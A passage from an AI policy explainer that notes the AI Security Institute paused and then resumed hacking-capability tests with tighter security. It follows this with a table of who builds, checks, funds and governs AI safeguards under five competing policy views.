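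Government testers have to follow the same advice. After its own July incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work in the week of 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI chose its own conditions for restarting, just as developers do. A government that wants an independent check on companies should arrange one for its own laboratory too.

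### Who does what under each view

Supporters of the five views assign these tasks differently. They seldom say who should pay for testing or basic research, so the entries in those two rows are partly inferences from the rest of each view.

| Task | Developers set the limits | Governments set the limits | Developers pay for harm | Nobody builds such systems yet | The danger is overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
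| Build safeguards | Developers | Developers, to a legal standard | Developers | Developers, for existing models | Developers and the organisations that use AI |
| Check safeguards | Developers and evaluators they invite | An agency or licensed evaluators | Insurers beforehand, courts afterwards | Governments, which also monitor chips and training | Developers, customers and auditors |
| Decide whether a more capable model goes ahead | Each developer, or developers jointly | An agency | Each developer, knowing it may have to pay | Governments, by treaty or law | Each developer |
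| Pay for testing | Developers | Developers through fees, or taxpayers | Developers, through insurance premiums | Taxpayers | Developers, with public money for society's defences |
| Do basic safety research | Developers, with outside researchers | Developers, public institutes and universities | Developers, perhaps with subsidies | Researchers, within limits set by treaty | Developers and universities |
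| Pay for it | Mostly developers | Developers and taxpayers | Developers and taxpayers | Taxpayers and donors | Developers and taxpayers |
| Make international agreements | Governments, after developers agree on standards | Governments | Not central to this view | Governments, before development resumes | Governments, if at all |
| Compensate victims | Developers, where existing law requires it | Developers, under existing liability | Developers and insurers, under stricter rules | Developers, for harm from existing models | Developers, under existing law |
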